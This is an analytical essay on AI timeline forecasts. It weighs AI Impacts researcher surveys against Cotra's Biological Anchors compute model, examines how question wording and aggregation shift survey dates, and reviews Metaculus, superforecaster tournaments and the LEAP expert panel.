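# How much expert surveys should count against compute models in AI timeline forecasts

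## The two kinds of forecast, and how Karnofsky compared them in 2021

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will match or surpass people at most work. Nobody has a settled method for making them. Most published forecasts come either from asking people what they expect or from calculations based on trends in computing power.

Forecasts based on asking people can come from surveys of AI researchers, expert panels, or forecasting websites such as Metaculus. The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In the earliest, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 answered. Each respondent matched probabilities with dates, and the team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. A respondent's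 answer doesn't show the reasoning behind it.

A compute model forecasts when advanced AI will arrive by estimating how much computation it needs and when that much will be available. The leading example in 2021 was Biological Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra used the human brain to estimate how large the AI system would need to be, then estimated when somebody could afford to train a system that large on the hardest tasks people do. Many of her assumptions are judgement calls, but she states them, so a critic can change one and see how far the date moves.

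The forecasts do not all concern the same event. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under one of his more concrete tests, AI would qualify if it could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at about the cost of human labour. By 2021 he had narrowed his focus to AI that can automate essentially all the human work that advances science and technology.

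High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the term used in the AI Impacts surveys, is more demanding than transformative AI because it requires that unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An AI that automated research but couldn't do plumbing could be transformative without being HLMI, so a probability for HLMI should, if anything, understate the probability of transformative AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no fixed meaning. In 2016 Karnofsky borrowed Wikipedia's definition, a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human being can, while looser uses require only that AI match people across most cognitive work. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, mostly avoids the term because experts use it so differently.

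How much a funder should spend now depends on when transformative AI will arrive. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of it arriving within twenty years at 10% or more. Without that belief, he wrote, Open Philanthropy would probably still have worked on the risks of AI, but would not have ranked them so high. Governments face the same problem even if they never commission a forecast. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that officials who choose between rushing a technology and regulating it are already relying on a guess about the future.

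### Karnofsky's table

Karnofsky compared the available forecasts in *AI Timelines*, a September 2021 post in his "Most Important Century" series, which argues that AI could make this century the most important in human history. The two most relevant rows of his comparison are below, followed by his own estimate.

| Source | By 2036 | Even odds | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 2060 | about 70% |
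| Biological Anchors | over 10% | about 2055 | about 80% |
| Karnofsky's own estimate | over 10% | about 2060 | about two-thirds |

He also listed Open Philanthropy's "semi-informative priors" report, which uses little more than how long people have been trying to build such AI and how much they have invested in it. Its estimated probabilities of such AI are 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

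Karnofsky never stated how much weight he gave each source. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, a 2022 critique by outside volunteers, found his numbers reasonable but asked him to state the weights. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he called Biological Anchors the forecast he found most informative and described his own best guesses as similar to it. He wrote in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* that the survey was consistent with his probabilities but "potentially not very informative". So he seems to have used the survey mainly as a check.

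Karnofsky's two-thirds for 2100 in the table suggests that he did not get his estimate by averaging. It is lower than both the survey's 70% and the model's 80%, and no weighted average of two numbers can fall below both. Something else lowered it, perhaps the 20% from the semi-informative priors report or a general caution about dramatic claims. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he describes applying such caution to the 2060 figure. On most topics his degree of confidence would translate to 60–65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought the claim carried a burden of proof.

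The 2036 figure is also oddly old. Karnofsky wrote "at least 10% within twenty years" in May 2016, which already meant at least 10% by 2036. The AI Impacts survey had only just gone out to respondents that month, and Cotra's report was four years away, so the table supported a number that Karnofsky already held.

Karnofsky's survey row uses the HLMI question. He noted in the table that slightly different wording, which a minority of respondents saw, produced much later dates, and he gave the details in a footnote elsewhere in the series. Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2061, but those asked instead about the full automation of labor, meaning machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply, gave it a 50% chance by about 2138. Respondents also did not expect machines to be able to replace AI researchers until around 2104, although AI research is one of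 the tasks that HLMI covers. Karnofsky took this as a sign that the respondents "simply weren't thinking very hard", but he still used the HLMI figures.

### What the weights changed

The simplest way to combine two forecasts is a linear pool, a weighted average of their probabilities. Call the survey's probability s, the model's m, and the weight on the survey w, a number between 0 and 1. Then

p = w·s + (1 − w)·m

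For 2036, the survey's probability is 20%. Karnofsky gives the compute model's probability only as "over 10%", so this calculation uses the lower bound of 10%. The pooled probability is then p = 0.10 + 0.10w, where w is the weight on the survey. Ignoring the survey gives 10%, weighting the two equally gives 15%, and ignoring the model gives 20%.

The formula can also be written p = m + w(s − m), so the weight acts only on the gap between the sources. In 2021 that gap was small, and probably smaller than the table suggests, because *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* gives Cotra's own best guess for 2036 as 18%, which leaves a range of 18% to 20%. For 2100 the pooled forecast lies between 70% and 80%, and its even-odds date falls between 2055 and 2060. A funder who trusted only the researchers would have had little reason to spend differently from one who trusted only Cotra.

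Other choices mattered more than how to weigh the survey against Cotra's report. Cotra thought anything from about 2% to about 45% could be defensible for 2036, a range several times wider than the gap between the two. Karnofsky said he could sympathise with figures as high as 40–50%. The volunteers behind the 2022 critique tried several statistical methods for combining the survey, Biological Anchors and the semi-informative priors report. Three gave 18% or 19% for 2036, and one gave 8%.

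The survey and the model agreed about 2036 whether respondents were asked about HLMI or full automation of labor, but they agreed about later dates only on the HLMI question. Grace and colleagues found that respondents gave full automation a 10% chance within twenty years of 2016. If Karnofsky had used that question for his survey row, s for 2036 would have been 0.10, and the pool would still have been between 10% and 18%. Respondents gave full automation even odds by 2138, which implies a probability below 50% by 2100. The model's figure for 2100 was 80%, so the choice of weight could have changed the pool by more than thirty points.

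### Who counts as an expert

Karnofsky doubted the survey because of his view of the expertise needed to forecast AI timelines. He thought the question draws on machine learning, neuroscience, animal behaviour, probability theory, growth economics and history. No job or degree covers all of these, and no academic field studies the question. He was not sure it was even suited to being an academic field, and it seemed to him more like running an election model or trading in a financial market than like political science or economics.

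He also thought that AI researchers had not put much effort into the question. The survey's data only partly support him. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they had thought about when HLMI would arrive, 33% answered "very little" or "a little", and 39% answered "a lot" or "a great deal". But respondents were rating themselves, and someone can think about a date for years without splitting the problem into parts that could be investigated. Karnofsky had made that complaint in 2016, when he called survey answers essentially off-the-cuff. The eighty-year gap between the answers to two nearly identical questions seems to me stronger evidence for his view than the self-ratings are against it.

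Karnofsky's last point was that building AI and forecasting it are different activities. He wrote that relying only on AI researchers for the date would be like relying on solar energy companies, or oil companies, to forecast climate change, because they have only part of the picture. The comparison raises two worries, since an oil company may lack the skill to model the climate and also has a stake in the answer. The stake is less of a concern for the survey, because 82% of its respondents worked in academia. The worry about skill does apply, and the people who run the surveys share it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2025 paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on two later rounds, describes its respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

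None of this by itself favours the compute model, because if nobody is an expert on the question, Cotra isn't either. But Karnofsky could say in her report's favour that experts can inspect the parts that fall within their fields. Machine-learning researchers reviewed Biological Anchors, and neuroscientists commented on a separate report about the brain's computing power that Cotra drew on. Karnofsky says that some reviewers disagreed significantly with the reports, but that none pointed to a clear expert consensus that the reports contradicted. This is a reason to consider the model, though how much weight it should get depends on its inputs.

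### The demand for a consensus

The sceptic's case, as Karnofsky set it out, is that the claim is wild and resembles the stories people tell themselves about their own importance. Ordinary readers cannot check the arguments, and the people who discuss them are a small, homogeneous and insular group. The sceptic concludes that it is sensible to wait until a mature field, with hundreds or thousands of experts criticising each other, reaches a consensus like the one on climate change. Karnofsky had felt most of this himself and agreed that the discussion was insular. He rejected only the conclusion, for three reasons.

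One was time. He compared the situation to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when anyone who looked at the growth in infections could see the case for expecting something big, but that case did not fit the patterns institutions were used to. The urgency depends on the forecast in dispute, so a sceptic can object that the argument is circular, but the objection is weaker because the forecast did not come only from the insular circle. Conference authors with no particular tie to it gave HLMI about a 20% chance by 2036, and even a rough 20% is enough to make waiting for decades look risky. Waiting would not have produced the consensus either. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* includes both Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who in early 2025 expected AI smarter than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of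 remote work is 2045.

He next replied that the best way to find the flaw in an argument is to publish it. Open Philanthropy had first tried talking to AI researchers and economists, but its staff could not state the case precisely enough for anyone to refute. So they wrote the technical reports and paid for outside reviews, and Karnofsky thought the hypothesis held up. His reply explains well how to attract criticism, but it is weaker as evidence that the forecast is right. Silence from critics means little if the people best placed to object find the subject too silly to bother with, a possibility he raises himself. The 2022 critique is an example of his method working, but it appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers already took the subject seriously.

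Finally, he argued that anyone who ignores every hypothesis without a consensus behind it will never be early to anything important. That is true, and it shows that consensus shouldn't be a condition for acting. But it does not help much in deciding how much to trust the forecast, because plenty of false ideas also lack a consensus. Karnofsky accepted "some risk of self-delusion and insularity" in order to act in time, but the sceptic's complaint was partly about what to believe, and I think that part still stands. A reader who accepts all three replies still has to decide how far to discount a forecast that a small group of like-minded people produced.

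### How independent the two sources were

Agreement between two forecasts is reassuring to the extent that their errors are unrelated. Karnofsky disclosed in the post that he was co-CEO of Open Philanthropy and that it had produced many of the technical reports. By the 2022 critique's count, six of the nine pieces he linked in the table came from Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy also helped pay for the survey, although the survey looks like the outside check. The 2017 paper acknowledges support from Open Philanthropy and two other institutes. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together funded the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) records one grant of $345,000, and Open Philanthropy also lists general support for AI Impacts, including $620,000 in 2023.

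AI Impacts has answered the charge that it might want to please its funders. Grace writes that money for this work has been easy to find, and that much of it goes to respondents to raise the response rate and so reduce bias. This reply is fairly convincing about the survey answers themselves. The 2016 invitation did not mention the survey's topic, and a grant to AI Impacts probably would not change what a conference author thinks about 2060. A shared funder is more likely to influence which questions get asked and which answers get attention.

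The survey and the model are also linked more directly. Cotra discusses the survey in Biological Anchors, so she knew its results when she published her own probabilities, and Karnofsky credits her report for his reading of the survey. He then chose the survey question whose later dates matched the model. This doesn't affect the linear pool, since a weighted average does not assume independence. But the near-agreement of 2021 deserves less confidence than it would if the two forecasts had been independent.

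Karnofsky now belongs to the other group in his own analogy. He joined Anthropic, a leading AI company, in 2025, and his wife is a co-founder and its president, which gives him a large financial stake in the company. In July 2025, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that humanity was "potentially about to introduce the second advanced species ever". That sounds much nearer than 2060, though he did not give a year.

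## Surveys of AI researchers, and how far the answers depend on the question

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost identical questions. Karnofsky's 2021 table used the 2016 survey, the only one available at the time. The later surveys reached more people, and as in 2016, changing the wording of a question shifted the forecast by decades.

### Who answers, and what they see

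For the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the team invited researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). The 2022 survey had 738 respondents. For 2023 the team added four more publication venues and wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone whose contact details they could find. About 15% took part, or 2,778 people, and AI Impacts paid roughly 2,000 of them $50 each. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new and old venues held similar opinions, which suggests that widening the pool did not by itself shift the results much.

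AI Impacts' report on the 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the dates moved earlier again. But in April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still gave the 2023 survey's date of 2047 as the researchers' median.

The survey software gives each respondent a random subset of the questions and, where a question has several wordings, picks one at random. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence and 774 answered the one about full automation of labor. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should hold about the same views on average. If their answers differ by more than sampling noise, the difference comes from the questions.

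### Two questions about nearly the same event

The high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) question covers every task, and the full automation of labor (FAOL) question covers every occupation. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

These are the years by which respondents, taken together, gave each event a 50% chance:

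| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

(The original paper on the 2016 survey put FAOL at 2138. Grace and colleagues put a similar small change, in the 2022 date for HLMI, down to revised code and data cleaning.)

The gap also puts the two milestones in the wrong order. According to *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Katja Grace meant the word "task" to be broad enough that a whole occupation counts as one complicated task. On that reading, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so HLMI can't arrive before FAOL, and FAOL should be at least as probable as HLMI by any given year. In 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 but did not give FAOL a 20% chance until 2051. Different people answered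 the two questions, so no individual need have contradicted themselves, but the answers from these two random samples of the same profession cannot both be right.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only people asked the HLMI question were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the FAOL group may have allowed for wars and collapses. Suppose HLMI has a 50% chance by 2047 if science goes on undisturbed, and no chance if it is disrupted. To explain the whole gap, the chance of disruption would then have to be above 60%, which would bring the overall figure below 20%. Few researchers can have thought disruption that likely over the next 24 years.

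Another possible explanation is that people think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. The survey offers weak evidence against this. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. They most often chose computer and mathematical work, which seems to include their own jobs. It received 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and health care with 56. No manual trade was in the top five.

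Respondents may also have read FAOL as requiring employers to adopt the machines. The definition rules this out, but readers with more time than a survey respondent have made the same mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, for example, describes the FAOL estimate as requiring "economic deployment".

The remaining possible explanation for the FAOL group's later dates is the order of the questions. The group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for the job they thought would be hardest to automate. Thinking through real jobs may have made them more careful, in which case the later dates are better considered. Or dwelling on the hardest job may have pushed their answers later. We can't tell which from the published data.

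One other result favours the earlier dates. The team asked people how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they started working in it, and projected that rate forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But each projection covers only one area of AI, and the last area to reach human level could take much longer than the median one.

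### Asking for a year or asking for a chance

The survey also asks for forecasts in two ways, and each respondent sees only one of them. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents give the number of years until an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years framing, they give the chance that it happens within, say, 10, 20 and 40 years.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the raw 2023 answers varied with the form of the question, though someone with a settled opinion would give matching answers either way. When asked how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a 50% chance, respondents gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and their median reached 50% only for the 40-year question. The fitted curves show a similar gap, reaching 50%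 after 17 years when the question fixed the probability and after 34 years when it fixed the number of years.

The two framing effects add up. Here is the chance that the median respondent gave, in each of the four groups, for an event within 20 years of 2023:

| | Named a year | Gave a chance |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 50% | 30% |
| FAOL | under 10% | 2% |

(The "under 10%" follows from the median answer that FAOL would take 40 years to reach a 10% chance.)

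The survey's estimate for 2043 ranges from 2% to 50%, depending on which version of the question researchers were randomly given. That is the range of s in the linear pool before anyone chooses a weight for it. Grace and colleagues say they do not know which framing is more accurate, so they count the two equally. That is reasonable, but it makes the 2047 date a compromise between one group of researchers who said about 2040 and another who said about 2057.

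### From three answers to one date

Grace and colleagues calculated the 2047 date, which no respondent gave, by fitting a curve to each person's three pairs of a year and a probability, then averaging the curves. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, which can match two points but usually not three. Adamczewski found that some of the fits were poor. One respondent thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the probability at 99.98%. Adamczewski substituted more flexible curves that pass through all three points, and the combined forecast hardly changed because most of the original fits were acceptable.

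The method of combining the curves matters much more. Averaging the years doesn't work because a few people give enormous numbers, which put the mean time until a 50% chance of FAOL at about 784,000 years. Grace and colleagues instead average everyone's probabilities for each calendar year. Adamczewski prefers the median probability. Among people who gave a chance of FAOL within 20 years, the mean was 12% and the median 2%, because most put it near zero and a minority put it high. For later centuries, the mean is below the median because a minority still doubt FAOL.

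Averaging also hides a split among researchers. Adamczewski found that one large cluster put the probability of FAOL by 2080 or 2100 near 0%, and another put it near 100%. The 50% date of 2116 therefore reflects the balance between the two groups and matches relatively few researchers' own views.

His most consequential change was to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of a single question and give them equal weight. These are his results for 2023:

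| Answers used | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His table has 2110 for the FAOL date that the paper gives as 2116.)

The move from 2047 to 2073 comes mostly from including the FAOL answers. On the mean curves, HLMI is at 50% in 2047 and FAOL is below 20%, so an equally weighted average of the two is below 35%. In 2110, HLMI is at 80% and FAOL is at 50%, so the average is 65%. The average therefore reaches 50% somewhere between those years. Switching from means to medians also affects the exact date, but Adamczewski reports that it barely changes the 50% date for either question alone.

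Merging the answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) is questionable if respondents understood FAOL as a different event, for instance one that includes adoption, because the merged curve would then not forecast any particular event. Adamczewski defends the merger on the grounds that the survey's published results already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree, and that keeping HLMI and FAOL apart lets readers pick the one they like. He has only moderate confidence in the merger and very low confidence in the choice of the median. The equal weights reflect ignorance about which question worked better. The merged estimate of 2073 is no more "what researchers think" than the HLMI estimate of 2047 is, but quoting 2047 alone discards the FAOL answers without a reason.

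Most people who quote the survey give only the HLMI date. Adamczewski looked at 20 scholarly articles that cite the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for human-level AI; six gave only the HLMI date, and none gave only the FAOL date. A VentureBeat headline gave even odds of AI beating humans at all tasks within 20 years. The survey team has been more open about FAOL. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) notes that its headline date "biasedly" leaves out the FAOL data, and the abstract of the 2023 paper gives both dates.

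### Grace's defence

In October 2025 Grace answered the survey's critics in the FAQ from AI Impacts. Much of her defence concerns who takes part. The response rate was 15%. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys which suggests a rate of about 10% for invitation lists this long, and a similar recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions annoyed them.

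The team also looked up demographic details of people who did not respond. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate, but they were only around a tenth of those invited. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the rest. A perfectly representative sample would therefore have produced a slightly earlier date, which counts against the suspicion that enthusiasts for early AI were overrepresented in the survey.

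This is a good answer to the charge of a skewed sample, but it doesn't address wording, because a perfect sample of researchers would presumably still answer 20 years to one question and 30% to the other. Grace's defence on wording is that the team is open about the problem. They ask every version each time, keep the versions the same from year to year, and report how far the answers diverge. They also test questions by having people talk through their reasoning as they answer. These practices help a reader see the problem, but not decide which answer to believe.

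Grace calls the survey's dates rough estimates and concedes that "Where trustworthy quantitative models are available, of course those are better." But the model-based forecasts that Grace and colleagues list have median dates ranging from 2052, for a version of Biological Anchors, to beyond the year 3000, for a model based on the rate of new insights. A critic who finds the survey unstable and prefers models therefore has to defend a particular model as trustworthy.

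### What survives

Comparisons over time are the most reliable. If the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) makes answers too early, it presumably did so in both 2022 and 2023, so most of the distortion cancels out. Between those two rounds, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier. Grace and colleagues tested both shifts among respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing and found them far larger than chance would produce. In 2023, even under the framing that produced later dates, respondents put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both framings combined in 2022.

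The survey took place in October 2023, after the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so researchers were clearly reacting to something, but it is harder to say whether they reacted by the right amount. The survey also covers narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. For the 32 that appeared in both years, the average date moved only one year earlier, and eleven moved later. This differs from HLMI's thirteen-year shift partly because a task expected within ten years cannot move thirteen years earlier. But over the longer run, of 18 tasks that were already in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer rounds, while HLMI had an earlier one. Researchers would not produce that pattern if they based their HLMI dates on their views about particular tasks.

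A shift in forecasts also doesn't show how accurate they are. Researchers could have moved their forecasts 13 years in the right direction and still be decades out. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had forecast slower progress over the previous 18 months than actually occurred. This is slight evidence in favour of the question wordings that produce earlier dates.

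Disagreement among researchers also remains in Adamczewski's merged data, where a quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%. Only some of that spread comes from the wordings, because people who were asked exactly the same question also differed widely. The survey therefore doesn't support a confident date, early or late, since its respondents did not collectively believe in one.

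### What researchers think of scaling

Surveys can also bear on compute models without producing a date. In a poll included in a 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This directly challenges compute models' assumption that once enough computation is available, the methods to use it will be too. The challenge is hard to turn into a number, because a researcher who thinks that AGI needs a new idea might expect that idea next year or next century, and "current approaches" could mean today's exact methods or anything built on neural networks.

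The AI Impacts respondents gave computation more credit, at least for past progress. In 2023 they estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade if each of five inputs, taken separately, had been halved. They thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. But the five estimates were fairly close together, and Grace and colleagues read them as evidence against the view that cheap computing is the dominant driver. They also noticed an unexpected number of answers of exactly 0% or 100%, and suspected that some people had misunderstood the question.

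## Metaculus, superforecasters and expert panels, and how human forecasts have scored

Nobody scores the individual researchers who answer the AI Impacts surveys, but Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs tournaments and expert panels, score people's forecasts against what happened. By late 2026, enough of their questions had resolved to show how well people forecast AI a few years ahead.

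### Metaculus's two questions

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus. For a question about a date, each participant enters a probability curve over possible dates. The site merges the curves into one, giving recent forecasts more weight, and publishes the median. Participants earn scores for accuracy. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, this encourages them to revise their forecasts as news comes in.

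Metaculus has two main questions about AGI. A user, Anthony (2020), posted the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. It requires a single system that can do several things a typical college graduate could easily do. For example, the system must solve the maths part of the SAT from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. It must also be able to explain how it works.

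The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, followed in August 2020. The system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions and can send images and audio. Longterm Wiki lists the other requirements as robotic skills and high scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and APPS, a set of programming problems.

Neither question tests whether AI can do people's jobs. Longterm Wiki warns that a system could meet every criterion and still not act independently enough to replace a worker. AI could also take over most office work without meeting every criterion, if no one had yet combined it with a capable robot.

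These are the medians for the easier question, from The Decoder up to 2023 and from Metaculus after that:

| When people forecast | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2051 | 31 |
| 2022 | October 2042 | 20 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | 3 |
| Late 2024 | December 2026 | 2 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 2 |
| By August 2026 | June 2028 | 2 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | 1 |

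Most of the change came in about a year, between 2022 and 2023. After that the date mostly moved later, and January 2026 passed without a system that met the criteria. So the 2023 median was too early, whereas most of the misses described below were too late. The criteria may partly explain this miss, since AI companies have little reason to make one system do this particular mix of things and announce it.

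The Metaculus median for the harder question has also moved back and forth. In early 2025 it was April 2030, by October 2025 it was June 2033, and in the second half of 2026 it was 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. The blogger Alexander (2023), in *Through a glass darkly*, had already described Metaculus as volatile and possibly prone to overreacting to particular events.

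### How it differs from a survey

Metaculus forecasters can update their forecasts at any time, so the forecasts reflect a new model within days, while the AI Impacts surveys are a year or more apart. Scoring is less of an advantage on the AGI questions, because a forecaster who is wrong may not find out for decades. Any pressure to be accurate has to come from questions that resolve sooner. Participants also choose themselves, and without an invitation list nobody can compare those who answered with those who declined, as AI Impacts did.

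Forecasters have a mediocre record on AI questions that have resolved. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored 69 questions from a tournament with cash prizes that Open Philanthropy had commissioned. About 70% of the forecasts beat a uniform guess, which spreads the probability evenly over the whole range. But their average score was 0.70, below the average of 2.17 for all Metaculus questions of the same kind. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The error about computing power may be less relevant to compute models than it sounds, because one of the measures covered supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

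Metaculus is not independent of compute models either, because its forecasters can read them. In October 2025, the "key factors" on the page for the easier question included long-term contracts for computing capacity and export controls on chips. This is only weak evidence of what influenced forecasters, since neither factor had received a vote, while a joke had 22. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* found in April 2026 that prediction markets and compute models both had central estimates in the 2030s, as one would expect if forecasters were borrowing from the models.

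Borrowing would change the linear pool. Suppose a fraction a of the Metaculus probability comes from the compute model, m, and the rest comes from other evidence, o. With a weight of w on Metaculus, the pool becomes

p = w(1 − a)·o + [1 − w(1 − a)]·m

If a is 0.4, someone who weights the two sources equally is in effect giving the model 70% and the other evidence 30%. Nobody has measured a, so the example shows only the direction of the error.

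### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters are people with top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on near-term political events. For four months the participants forecast the risks from threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and tried to persuade each other.

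Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved when the institute scored them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025). Both groups had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
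| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. One reason is that the experts were also more optimistic about green technology, where optimism made forecasts less accurate. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts' lead on AI may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

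Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the trend rule. This result gives some support to compute models, which also extend trends. However, many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple rules, and a compute model also needs a judgement about how much computation is enough.

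### LEAP and the AGI that panelists must agree on

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025, puts new questions each month to several hundred computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found wide disagreement on the first questions. About half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

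For AGI timelines, the relevant results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. LEAP's definition of AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
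- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The institute's heading gives 2050 without the condition, which matters because an 80% chance of AGI this century and an even chance of it by 2050 if it comes multiply to a 40% chance by 2050. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they multiply medians from separate answers. LEAP's experts are clearly more cautious than the AI researchers in the 2023 survey, who gave even odds by 2047 to high-level machine intelligence, which also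 covers physical work and should therefore come later.

The question is also about what panelists will believe, so nobody has to design a test for AGI in advance. But recognition may lag behind the event, so an expert who expects AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument over whether it has arrived, should answer 2045. A dispute over one of LEAP's earlier questions suggests that such arguments are likely.

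That question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match for reality. In November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* raised two objections. First, even the "slow" scenario seemed close to AGI, which might have shifted answers towards fast progress. One of LEAP's researchers replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

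The second objection was that the institute had misreported what its 23% figure meant. It had said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but respondents had predicted the share of panelists who would choose "rapid". A respondent could write 23% whether they were sure of that share or thought it only slightly more likely than not. By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The earlier reading still spread, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated it as "only a 23% chance".

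The AGI question escapes this second problem, because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

### How far off the recent forecasts were

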